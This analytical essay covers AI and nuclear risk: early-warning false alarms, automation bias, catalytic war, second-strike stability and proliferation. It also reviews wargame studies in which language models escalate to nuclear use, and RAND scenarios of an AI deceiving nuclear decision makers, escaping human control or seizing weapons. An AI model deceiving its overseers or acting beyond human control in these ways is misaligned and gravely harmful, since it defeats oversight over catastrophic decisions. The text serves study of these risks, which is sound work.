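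AI currently seems to play a modest role in nuclear warning, command and crisis decisions. The News (2026), reporting on SIPRI's latest yearbook, describes a belief that AI in nuclear command systems does only support work, such as maintenance and monitoring. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, surveyed official, technical and media sources and found signs of a wider range of uses, including in radars and early-warning platforms in China and in diagnostics and maintenance in the United States. Secrecy makes both accounts uncertain. China publishes few details of its nuclear command structure, and Indian officials are reluctant to discuss nuclear uses of AI.

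### False alarms

The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* recounts a Soviet false alarm. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow, monitoring computers that searched satellite data for signs of an American attack. A siren sounded and the word "launch" appeared on the screen, with a reliability rating of "high". Petrov telephoned the duty officer and reported a false alarm. The screen then showed more launches, five in all, and he again said the alarm was false. The system had in fact mistaken sunlight on cloud tops for missiles.

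Petrov had several reasons for doubt. He knew that the Soviet Union had rushed the system into service only months earlier and that it had glitches. Technicians could not find the missiles on radar or through telescopes. He also thought it made no sense for the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

Software could easily have made the comparison with radar. The other two reasons would have been much harder to automate in 1983, since one meant distrusting the machine's reliability rating and the other required some idea of how an enemy would fight. A modern language model could probably produce the argument about five missiles, if only because so many people have written about Petrov. It is less clear whether the model would find the equivalent argument in a situation nobody had written about.

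There was also little to catch a mistake by Petrov. The duty officer passed his message up without asking for an explanation. He might have passed up a report that the attack was real just as readily, at a time when the Soviet Union was convinced that the Americans were preparing to strike. Nobody knows what the Soviet leaders would then have done.

The opposite lesson is also possible, because a poor machine caused the alarm and a better one might never have raised it. Some Chinese experts take this view of AI. Saalman cites an academic at Dalian Maritime University who argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and misjudgement less likely. A 2018 Tsinghua University report includes a related argument, that better reconnaissance would give leaders more credible information about rivals they did not trust.

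AI may well reduce the number of false alarms. The danger also depends on whether anyone believes them, however, and that could change in the other direction. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system would detect 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one night in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. AI then reduces false alarms to one night in 100,000. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an alarm is real is:

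P(attack, given alarm) = P(alarm, given attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm)

The answer depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded.

| | Chance of attack that night | Chance the alarm is real, old system | Chance the alarm is real, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1% | about 9% |
| Night in a severe crisis | 1 in 1,000 | about 91% | about 99% |

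On an ordinary night, an alarm from the better system would still be false about ten times out of eleven, but officers who had never seen a false alarm might not treat it as probably false. Suppose they believed 1% of the old system's false alarms but 20% of the new one's. Even with a tenth as many false alarms, the chance of someone believing one on a given night would double, from 1 in a million to 2 in a million. In a severe crisis, officers would be right to take any alarm more seriously, which makes it harder for someone like Petrov to object when the alarm is false.

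### Trust in machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine even when its output is uncertain or wrong. The Federation of American Scientists expects it to be strongest when people are short of time, overloaded with information and facing high stakes, conditions typical of a nuclear alert. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a system because it has been wrong before. Officers who rely on software for years may lose the skill to check it.

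For these reasons, the Federation thinks people often overrate the protection a human in the loop provides. Petrov helped because he had grounds to doubt the warning and acted on them, but an officer who cannot tell how a program reached its conclusion has fewer grounds to doubt it.

SIPRI (2025), in a paper on the nuclear effects of military AI, warned that opaque recommendations from a decision-support system could bias leaders towards acting. One plausible reason is that recommendations are usually to take some action. But machine advice could also be useful in a crisis. A program that always listed innocent explanations for an alarm would give a frightened officer a reason to wait, and would be worth having even if it were not right very often.

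Errors in these systems could also lead countries to misread each other. The Federation describes how a strange output caused by faulty data might look like enemy deception, while analysts might dismiss real signs of an attack because they conflicted with a model's output. If a malfunction led one country to put its forces on alert, another might take this for a deliberate threat and respond, which would seem to confirm the original mistake.

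### Deception and catalytic war

An adversary could try to cause such mistakes on purpose. SIPRI considers machine learning systems particularly susceptible to attacks that lead them to misjudge threats. But a nuclear power has little reason to convince a rival that a nuclear attack is under way, because the rival might retaliate. It is more likely to want to hide its preparations or exaggerate its strength, though either deception could still go badly wrong.

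A third party might want one nuclear power to believe that another is attacking it, so that the two are drawn into a catalytic war. Maas and colleagues define catalytic escalation as nuclear war between two actors that a third triggers by malicious action against either one's command and control. The third party might be a government that hopes two enemies will ruin each other, or a group that wants destruction for its own sake.

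"Catalytic" has a narrower meaning here than "catalyst". AI is a catalyst whenever it speeds or eases a catastrophe whose destructive force comes from another technology, even if no third party is involved and nobody wants a war. A catalytic war always involves a malicious third party, who could forge evidence or break into computers without AI. If an AI warning system raised a false alarm by itself and a war followed, AI would be a catalyst but the war would not be catalytic. If a terrorist group started a war by using AI to fake evidence of an attack, both terms would apply.

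AI could help a third party mainly by producing disinformation and by making cyberattacks more precise or larger. Disinformation makes it harder for leaders and the public to agree on what is happening. Victims of a cyberattack often cannot tell quickly who is responsible, so a government might blame its main rival. It could also mistake an attack on computers that serve its conventional forces for an attack on its nuclear command.

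A third party would probably find it very difficult to start a nuclear war this way from peacetime, because it would have to fool a government with several independent sources of information and keep fooling it until someone ordered a launch. A fake video of a president declaring war, for example, would not make missiles appear on radar. A third party could more plausibly make an existing crisis worse, when each government already half expects an attack and has less time to check the evidence.

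### Time to decide

The Federation considers shorter decision times the most structurally significant way AI affects strategic stability. The Global Challenges Foundation warns that AI could speed up military operations in a crisis so much that leaders feel compelled to act.

Faster analysis would seem to give leaders more time to decide, not less, because a missile takes just as long to arrive. In a case with hypothetical figures, a government has 20 minutes between the first detection and the last moment at which it could respond. If assessment takes ten minutes and transmission takes four, leaders have six minutes to decide. If AI reduces assessment to three minutes, they have 13. By this reasoning, AI in early warning should make rash decisions less likely.

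The time saved by faster analysis could be lost if people then expected leaders to respond faster. The Federation argues that rapid information creates this expectation and makes checking and consultation seem like delay. An opponent might also see delay as weakness. A government could in principle reserve the saved minutes for deliberation, but it would have to do so under the pressure of a crisis.

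AI could also shorten the time leaders have to decide by speeding up a conventional war that preceded any nuclear alarm. SIPRI points out that many countries' conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander system can launch missiles with either kind of warhead. A conventional strike could therefore look like the start of a nuclear attack. If AI allowed armies to strike more targets in a day, leaders would have to interpret more of these ambiguous events, with less time for each. India and Pakistan would have especially little time because they are neighbours, and missiles could cross between them quickly.

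Mistakes made in a hurry may also be hard to undo. Leaders who have ordered a strike or publicly blamed another country may not want to look weak by backing down, even if they learn that the information was wrong. By then the other side will also have reacted.

### Transmitting the order

Late in the Cold War, long before modern AI, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to automate part of the nuclear launch process. According to Maas and colleagues, it still had a few human operators, but once switched on in a crisis it could launch the Soviet arsenal semi-automatically if its sensors detected signs of nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin.

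A system that ensures retaliation even if a country's leaders die arguably makes war less likely, because those leaders have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But it also leaves very few people to notice a mistake. The requirement for two signals gives some protection, since a false detection and a communications failure would rarely coincide by chance. In a crisis, though, a single event such as a conventional strike or a cyberattack might cause both.

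Some American commentators have called for an AI version of Dead Hand, but senior US defence officials have rejected the idea. Maas and colleagues found that few states seemed interested in automating nuclear launch. Several states have promised to keep humans in control, although SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* finds no consensus on what human control means.

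More ordinary uses of AI at this stage could reduce the risk. A program that predicted equipment failures would help engineers repair a communication link before a crisis, making leaders less likely to mistake a breakdown for the effects of an attack.

### Six routes to escalation

AI could also contribute to nuclear war from outside the command system, in ways the five stages leave out. Maas and colleagues describe six routes to nuclear war, some inside that system and some outside it.

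| Route | How it could make nuclear use more likely |
|---|---|
| AI in nuclear decisions | A system authorises a launch or selects targets with too little human supervision |
| Pressure on human leaders | Conflict moves faster, or fear of a rival's AI leads to rushed decisions |
| AI in surrounding systems | A failure in an electrical grid or intelligence network affects nuclear command |
| A less reliable information environment | Disinformation misleads leaders, or gives a third party a way to provoke war |
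| AI-assisted cyberattacks | An attack disrupts nuclear command, or a government misreads its purpose |
| Wider effects on the nuclear balance | States fear for their ability to retaliate, or adopt unsafe AI in a race |

Only the first route gives an AI system authority over nuclear weapons, and governments seem least willing to take it. The other five could lead to nuclear war even if people made every nuclear decision, so a promise never to let a machine launch a missile would not address them.

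The list helps identify dangers but doesn't show how large they are, because Maas and colleagues present the routes as hypothetical scenarios without probabilities. They also set a fairly low threshold for global catastrophe, a million deaths across several regions, which a nuclear war could pass without coming close to ending humanity.

Experts have been divided since at least 2018, when RAND held workshops at which specialists in AI and nuclear strategy imagined the world of 2040. Many of the AI specialists doubted that the technology would be good enough by then to play a significant part in nuclear decisions, because adversaries could hack it or corrupt its training data. The nuclear strategists replied that AI could raise tensions even if it worked poorly, as long as an adversary believed that it worked well. Some participants hoped that a very reliable AI system might eventually help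 prevent nuclear war. The RAND researchers thought this was far in the future and that the years before it would be especially dangerous, because governments might rely on AI before it was mature.

AI has advanced very quickly since those workshops, so it is harder to argue that it will be too weak to matter. But the sceptics' specific worries persist. In 2025, SIPRI still listed manipulation by adversaries, bias and unreliable performance in unfamiliar conditions as serious limitations.

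### Language models as national leaders

Most of this work is reasoning about what might happen, but researchers have also run experiments in which language models play national leaders in a crisis.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that are now long out of date. In each simulation, a single model played all eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace negotiations to nuclear strikes. Each model played three starting scenarios ten times each, for a total of 150 simulations. One scenario was neutral, one began with an invasion and one began with a cyberattack.

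GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons in the simulations. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, nuclear actions made up between 0.13% and 0.21% of all actions. Because a simulation could contain hundreds of actions, GPT-3.5 still averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation in the neutral scenario. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time, once justifying an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

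Small changes to a language model's instructions or settings can greatly reduce how much it escalates in simulations. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated the neutral scenario with a small model that had little safety training. Telling the model to consider ways to de-escalate before choosing its actions cut its average escalation score by 57%, and its nuclear actions fell from 0.08 per country per simulation to none. Reducing the randomness of its output lowered the score by 48%. The paper concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security work were premature.

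The result is encouraging, but the fall to zero is less impressive than it sounds because the original rate amounts to only about six nuclear actions across eight countries and ten simulations. The scores also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a military planner might find the more cautious advice useless and remove the instruction. If a 50-word instruction can make a model more cautious, a different one could presumably make it more aggressive.

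Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game made some actions more escalatory than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that they were accidental.

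At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for limited military use, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack, which would hit the enemy's homeland. The exception to tactical use was a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Each model played a side 14 times, with these results:

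| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose an extreme action just short of all-out war, and the game's accident rule escalated it.

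No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and attacks did little to deter opponents, who de-escalated after only 25% of them.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. In games without one, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. Payne suggests that training had made it strongly reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. However, the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

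### Can these games predict a real crisis?

These results do not forecast how often human leaders would use nuclear weapons in a comparable crisis. Nobody knows that rate, but it is surely far below 95%. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite several severe crises.

The rules of Payne's game probably explain part of the result. After each turn, the side that had taken the more escalatory action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear use against conventional forces brought a further advantage. Fighting damaged both sides' forces, but the game did not simulate civilian deaths or the need to rebuild a country. The models could see the outcomes of earlier turns, so they could have learned that restraint usually lost territory, and may have escalated simply because it was a good way to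 win.

The descriptions of the countries may also have encouraged escalation. They gave one leader a high tolerance for risk and a taste for dramatic gestures, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same descriptions, so the descriptions cannot have determined the results. This is a good answer to the claim that the models were only acting out a Cold War script, but it doesn't show that they would have used nuclear weapons as often in a less dramatic setting.

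No group of people played the same game for comparison, either. Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Rivera and colleagues also note that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious. Such comparisons are more informative than a raw rate of nuclear use because people and models face the same artificial rules.

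Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistics on every finding and that newer models may behave differently. He accepts that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The more realistic concern is that they will advise the people who make them. A model that treated tactical nuclear weapons as an ordinary bargaining tool would be a dangerous adviser even without authority, especially if the leaders were tired and inclined to trust it.

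For that purpose, the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour is more worrying than the 95% figure. A defence ministry might adopt a model because it was cautious in a slow, open-ended exercise, then find in a real crisis that its advice changed as a deadline approached. Real nuclear crises are likely to involve deadlines. The experiments are a reason to test models under time pressure, but they do not show that a model would push a human leader into nuclear war.

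### What AI contributes

In nearly all these cases, AI would be only a contributing cause, because most of what a nuclear war requires already exists. Governments have the weapons and the authority to launch them, and some have disputes serious enough to make an attack believable. AI would affect what leaders thought was happening, how confident they felt and how long they had to think.

AI might also help create the dispute behind a nuclear crisis. According to the Federation, a government that feared a rival's lead in AI might feel pressure to disrupt the rival's AI infrastructure first. If such an attack escalated to nuclear war, AI would be a contributing cause because the two sides were fighting over it, as oil or territory can be.

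AI would become the independent cause if a system that had escaped human control deliberately provoked a war between two nuclear powers. This would be a catalytic war with the AI system as the third party, and it would still depend on weapons that people had built and kept ready.

How much risk AI adds therefore depends heavily on policies unrelated to AI, such as when a government plans to launch its missiles. If it plans to launch before incoming missiles arrive, its leaders could start a war within minutes of believing a false report from warning software. The same report would probably cause a frightening half-hour but no war if the government planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory.

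## AI, second-strike forces and the spread of nuclear weapons

A government can wait until nuclear weapons have exploded on its territory before retaliating only if enough of its own weapons would survive the attack. AI could therefore increase the danger of nuclear war by making leaders doubt that their weapons would survive, even if no government used it in warning systems. It might also help more countries acquire nuclear weapons, although there is much less reason to expect that.

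### How a second-strike capability steadies a crisis

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed AI and deterrence with 80,000 Hours in March 2026. They explained that the United States protects its nuclear weapons by spreading them among silos, submarines and bombers, while Britain relies on submarines alone, and Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. A first strike would be suicidal as long as enough weapons would survive to devastate the attacker. This is known as mutual assured destruction.

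*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes a situation as stable when neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. War could still happen, but only if someone deliberately chose it.

A simple model shows where the pressure comes from. Suppose that leaders think there is a probability p that the enemy is about to attack, and that otherwise there will be no war. Let D be the harm they would suffer if the enemy struck first, and F the harm if they struck first and the enemy retaliated with whatever it had left. Striking first then looks better only if:

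p > F / D

If both arsenals could survive an attack, going first would hardly help, so F might be 95 and D 100. Leaders would have to be more than 95% sure that an attack was coming. If AI made both arsenals easy to destroy, F might fall to 40, and leaders could decide to strike even if they thought an attack less likely than not. Each side would also know that the other faced the same temptation, which would raise p. (The figures are invented.)

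If only one side's weapons became vulnerable, that side would still gain little by attacking an enemy whose weapons were safe, because F would stay high. But it would have more reason to launch its missiles at the first warning, before it lost them, which would make false alarms more dangerous.

### The case for concern

Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe three ways a country could escape nuclear retaliation. It could destroy all of a rival's weapons in a "splendid first strike", disable the network that carries the order to retaliate, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived. AI might help with all three, but most of the debate is about the first.

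Submarines and mobile missiles survive because rivals cannot find them. Governments probably already collect more data from satellites and other sensors than their analysts can review, and machine learning is good at finding patterns in large datasets. Bracken (2026) writes in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* that AI, together with other technologies, can now track moving targets that nobody could reliably track until recently. He compares this to the phone apps that car insurers use to monitor their customers' driving. The comparison probably overstates how easily military targets can be tracked, since those drivers installed the app themselves and a missile crew is trying to hide.

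Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike affordable. Such a strike has always been too expensive because the attacker has to spend far more than the defender. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, stopping a missile costs ten times as much as building one. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. If the country with the lead could build interceptors for $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, stopping a missile would cost a tenth as much as building one.

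These numbers do not quite fit together. A tenfold saving would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, which would only make the two sides' costs equal, and reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold saving. Pimpale also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where direct production costs make up 31% to 51% of spending. If AI made everything else free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. Pimpale expects savings in production too, because production costs include engineers' work and components that are expensive mainly because of the research behind them. That may be right, but a tenfold saving needs nearly all of the expected savings to happen, so the argument is more convincing as a reason to watch costs than as a forecast.

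### The case against

An attacker would have to find and destroy almost all of its enemy's nuclear forces at about the same time. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could ruin the attacker. Suppose there are 100 targets and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is only about 37%. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.99% chance against each.

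The chances might not be independent if one AI system found all the targets. The system could either work perfectly or fail because of a single flaw, so the chance of complete success might be much closer to 99%. But leaders would have to risk their country on a system that nobody could have tested in a real attack.

The defender would also respond. Lalwani and Winter-Levy point out that many countermeasures, such as building decoys or moving launchers faster, are cheap and need no advanced AI. A country behind in AI could therefore still protect its weapons.

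The most thorough version of this case is by Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, reviews Geist's 2023 book and explains its two main reasons for doubting that computers can lift the "fog of war". First, information about an enemy may be wrong, perhaps because the enemy planted it. Software needs some theory of which data to ignore, and it cannot get that theory from the data alone. Second, extra data rules out some mistaken pictures of the battlefield, but the work of combining it can grow faster than the available computing power, so a calculation that would eventually find every launcher could take far too long to be useful.

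According to Lin, the second reason applies only to the worst possible case, which commanders may never meet, and an approximate answer often takes far less computing. Approximate answers would help on an ordinary battlefield, where destroying most of the enemy's tanks may be enough to win. They would help much less with a disarming strike, because a nearly right answer could miss a submarine. The defender would also be trying hard to create the worst case.

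AI could help the defender hide its forces. Geist argues that AI would be most useful to the defender because it knows its own forces and can test countermeasures in simulations, while the attacker has to guess what those countermeasures will be. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports his suggestion that AI may become a "fog of war machine" that preserves deterrence by making deception more effective.

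Predictions that hiding would soon become impossible have a poor record. Lin quotes a US Air Force chief of staff who said in 1996 that, in the first quarter of the 21st century, it would become possible to find and target anything moving on the earth's surface. That period has ended with no public sign that any country can do this. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that two leading scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and that they repeated the warning 17 years later.

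Still, Winter-Levy says the United States tracked Soviet submarines rather well for part of the Cold War, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but never well enough for a splendid first strike.

### Could AI move faster than the defences?

Much of the debate in 2025 and 2026 has been about speed. If AI improved an attacker's abilities faster than the defender could adapt, there might be a period in which a disarming strike looked possible. According to Perry World House, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think a great power's development of superintelligent AI could create such periods. They propose "mutually-assured AI malfunction", in which rivals deter one another from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

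Nuclear forces change slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the newest class of American missile submarine. Construction of the first one formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. This is a good reason not to assume that states will adapt in time, but it applies mostly to expensive equipment. Decoys, for example, should take much less than a decade to build.

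The attacker's armed forces would also need time to test a new system and change their plans, especially because a mistake could destroy their country. A rival would notice a vast network of new sensors or interceptors during construction. Winter-Levy is more worried about better software for analysing data that a government already collects, because a rival might not notice the change.

AI's rapid progress makes a sudden jump of this kind harder to rule out. But its successes in mathematics are weak evidence that it could find hidden weapons, because defenders can move their weapons and plant false clues, and mathematics has no equivalent. On the public evidence, the case against a splendid first strike is stronger than the case for one, at least while the defender has a few years to respond. It is much less secure if AI goes from below human ability to far above it in a few months, which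 Lalwani and Winter-Levy say could change their conclusion.

### Why a false belief can be dangerous

Nuclear strategists argued at RAND's workshops that AI could raise tensions even if it worked poorly. The model above shows why, since p, F and D are all leaders' estimates. Leaders who wrongly believed that AI had exposed their weapons would feel the same pressure as leaders who were right.

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) says that a capability that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. It could frighten a rival into acting while leaving it with plenty of weapons to fire.

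Such fears seem to have affected Russian policy. According to Geist and Lohn, Moscow once expected its mobile missiles to survive an attack and planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles. It seems to have dropped that plan because it feared the United States could threaten the mobile missiles. Moscow then invested again in silo-based missiles, which an enemy can locate easily, so Russia might have to launch them during an attack or lose them. Whether or not the fear was justified, this posture could put great pressure on Russian leaders to launch first in a crisis.

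A government that feared losing its nuclear weapons in an attack could also authorise more people to launch them, or arrange for them to launch automatically. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, call such measures extraordinarily dangerous because they would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most valuable work better than people.) *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that nuclear powers will move closer to hair-trigger alert and take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Even driving missile trucks faster to avoid detection would make accidents more likely.

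These reactions might then lead states to use more AI in nuclear command. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike forces, the less likely it is to use AI there in dangerous ways. A state that lost this confidence might automate more of its warning and launch procedures because it felt short of time. Horowitz admits that there is too little evidence to test any of this yet, and that the risks could instead make leaders more cautious.

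Some governments may want a partial capability anyway. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute over its value. Most academic specialists think destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be close to pointless because the rest would still devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing 20. The United States therefore has a reason to acquire AI for this purpose even if it doesn't make a splendid first strike possible, and Russia and China cannot be sure that the United States would stop at limiting damage.

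The political setting makes misjudgement more likely. Kimball writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence, and have held no sustained talks on how to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Goldstein and Salib's conclusion holds whichever side is right about submarines. If deterrence survives, the winner of a race to build AGI will not rule the world, because its rivals can still threaten nuclear retaliation. If AGI undermines deterrence, attempts to save deterrence will themselves be a grave danger. The second claim seems right even if those attempts succeed, since an arms race can preserve everyone's ability to retaliate and still end in an accident.

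### Why information matters less for building a bomb

AI could also affect how many countries have nuclear weapons. Its most obvious contribution is information, which is less useful here than in biology. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear weapons are primitive by today's standards and predate modern computing. Many governments without nuclear weapons could probably build them but have chosen not to. For other governments, and for any terrorist group, the main obstacle is still obtaining fissile material.

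The difference matters even if AI improves knowledge by the same amount in both fields. Suppose that a group needs both knowledge and materials, and that AI raises its chance of getting the knowledge from 10% to 40%. If it has a 20% chance of getting the materials, its chance of success rises from 2% to 8%. If its chance of getting the materials is 1 in 10,000, its chance of success rises from 1 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000. Both are fourfold increases, but the second group would still almost certainly fail. (These figures are invented too.)

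A government with money and factories, by contrast, could use AI to save its engineers time. If Pimpale is right that AI will make complicated engineering much cheaper, a nuclear programme might become cheaper too. It would still need large installations that other countries could notice.

AI might have a greater effect on which countries want nuclear weapons. An essay in *Foreign Affairs* links the coming spread of nuclear weapons to doubts about American security guarantees. Goldstein and Salib think a country with a decisive lead in AGI could fight proxy wars with impunity, which would give weaker countries another reason to want a deterrent.

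The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that "more may be better", since mutual assured destruction would stabilise every rivalry. But mutual assured destruction requires weapons that can survive an attack, and a new arsenal, being small, would be the easiest for a rival with good AI to find and destroy. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, the period just before a country gets the bomb is the most dangerous part of the process. AI could lengthen that period if the first few weapons no longer offered much protection.

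### Language models and nuclear misuse

There is no nuclear equivalent of the laboratory trials with novices. Much of the relevant knowledge is secret, so a company cannot easily judge on its own whether its model is revealing something dangerous. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure setting. The two organisations then developed a program, called a classifier, that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones. Anthropic announced it in August 2025.

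The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that it could share without revealing classified information. Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial conversations (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

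These percentages imply that only about a quarter of the test conversations were harmless, or roughly 80 if there were 300 in total. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4% could still produce no false alarms among 80 conversations. A rate that high would matter because most people who ask a chatbot about nuclear subjects are presumably students or people following the news. When Anthropic tried the classifier on some of its real traffic, it wrongly flagged conversations about events in the Middle East. A model that then reviewed several flagged conversations together correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know that it was running.

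The detection results are encouraging, but Anthropic's announcement gives no findings about how much Claude could help someone who wanted a nuclear weapon. A classifier would be a sensible precaution even if Claude could help very little. The classifier protects only the models of companies that use it, and Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could adopt it.

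### New attackers and existing arsenals

The two weapons differ most in what holds people back and in whose behaviour AI could change.

| | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Main barrier to new actors | Skill, including tacit knowledge, and materials | Fissile material and the plant to produce it |
| What AI's advice could change | Possibly a good deal, since missing knowledge is part of the barrier | Little, while the material remains out of reach |
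| Ease of monitoring | Poor, because much of the work resembles ordinary research | Better, because the installations are large and the material is scarce |
| Weapons ready for use | No country admits to having any | Thousands of warheads |
| Chief concern about AI | More people could become able to attack | States with arsenals could become more likely to use them |

The division is not perfect, since some governments may be developing biological weapons in secret and another country could acquire nuclear ones. But new actors matter more in biology, partly because a pathogen, unlike a single nuclear bomb, can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it. Maas and colleagues cite an early definition by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković under which an act of nuclear terrorism that killed 10,000 people might not count as a global catastrophe, while an influenza pandemic that killed ten million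 would. A terrorist group with one bomb would threaten the whole world mainly if the explosion led nuclear-armed states to attack one another.

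## Could either weapon end humanity, and what would AI have to add?

Premise 1 of the argument is that some existing technologies could cause an existential catastrophe or set one in motion. It is easy to accept without much thought because nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens could kill enormous numbers of people, but killing everyone is a very different task from killing most people. Few researchers have asked in detail whether AI could use either weapon to kill everyone. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, examines that question.

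### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer describes a study he did with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", and they tried to disprove it.

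They built scenarios around nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and worked out how an AI system might exploit each danger and what obstacles it would face. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would want to. They counted only extinction, so a collapse of society that left survivors would not have refuted the hypothesis.

This strictness is useful because each scenario must explain how the last survivors would die, which vaguer accounts of AI catastrophe tend to omit. But three people's failure to find a scenario does not show that none exists. The word "conclusively" also excludes terrifying possibilities, such as a scenario with a one in twenty chance of killing everyone. The study is therefore better evidence about the obstacles to extinction than about its probability, which the team doubted anyone could usefully predict.

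### Would anyone survive an all-out nuclear war?

Vermeer's team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI system somehow launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland with radiation. Even in the worst case, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

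AI would not change any of these physical limits. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND researchers considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government might give AI a part in nuclear decisions, an AI system might deceive the people making those decisions, or it might gain unauthorised control of the weapons. These routes call for different precautions, but all three would use the same arsenal. The researchers "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints" and cause extinction.

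In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) also consider it unlikely that a nuclear war would directly cause extinction. They add that such a war would severely weaken the world's ability to deal with anything else.

The assumption that every warhead is used is deliberately extreme. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) considers it more likely that a country at war would use about half of its arsenal than all of it, and the largest war it proposes for future modelling involves 2,000 warheads. RAND's conclusion therefore has a good margin of safety at present, but the margin would shrink if arsenals grew back towards their 1980s peak of more than 70,000 warheads.

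### Pandemics and the last survivors

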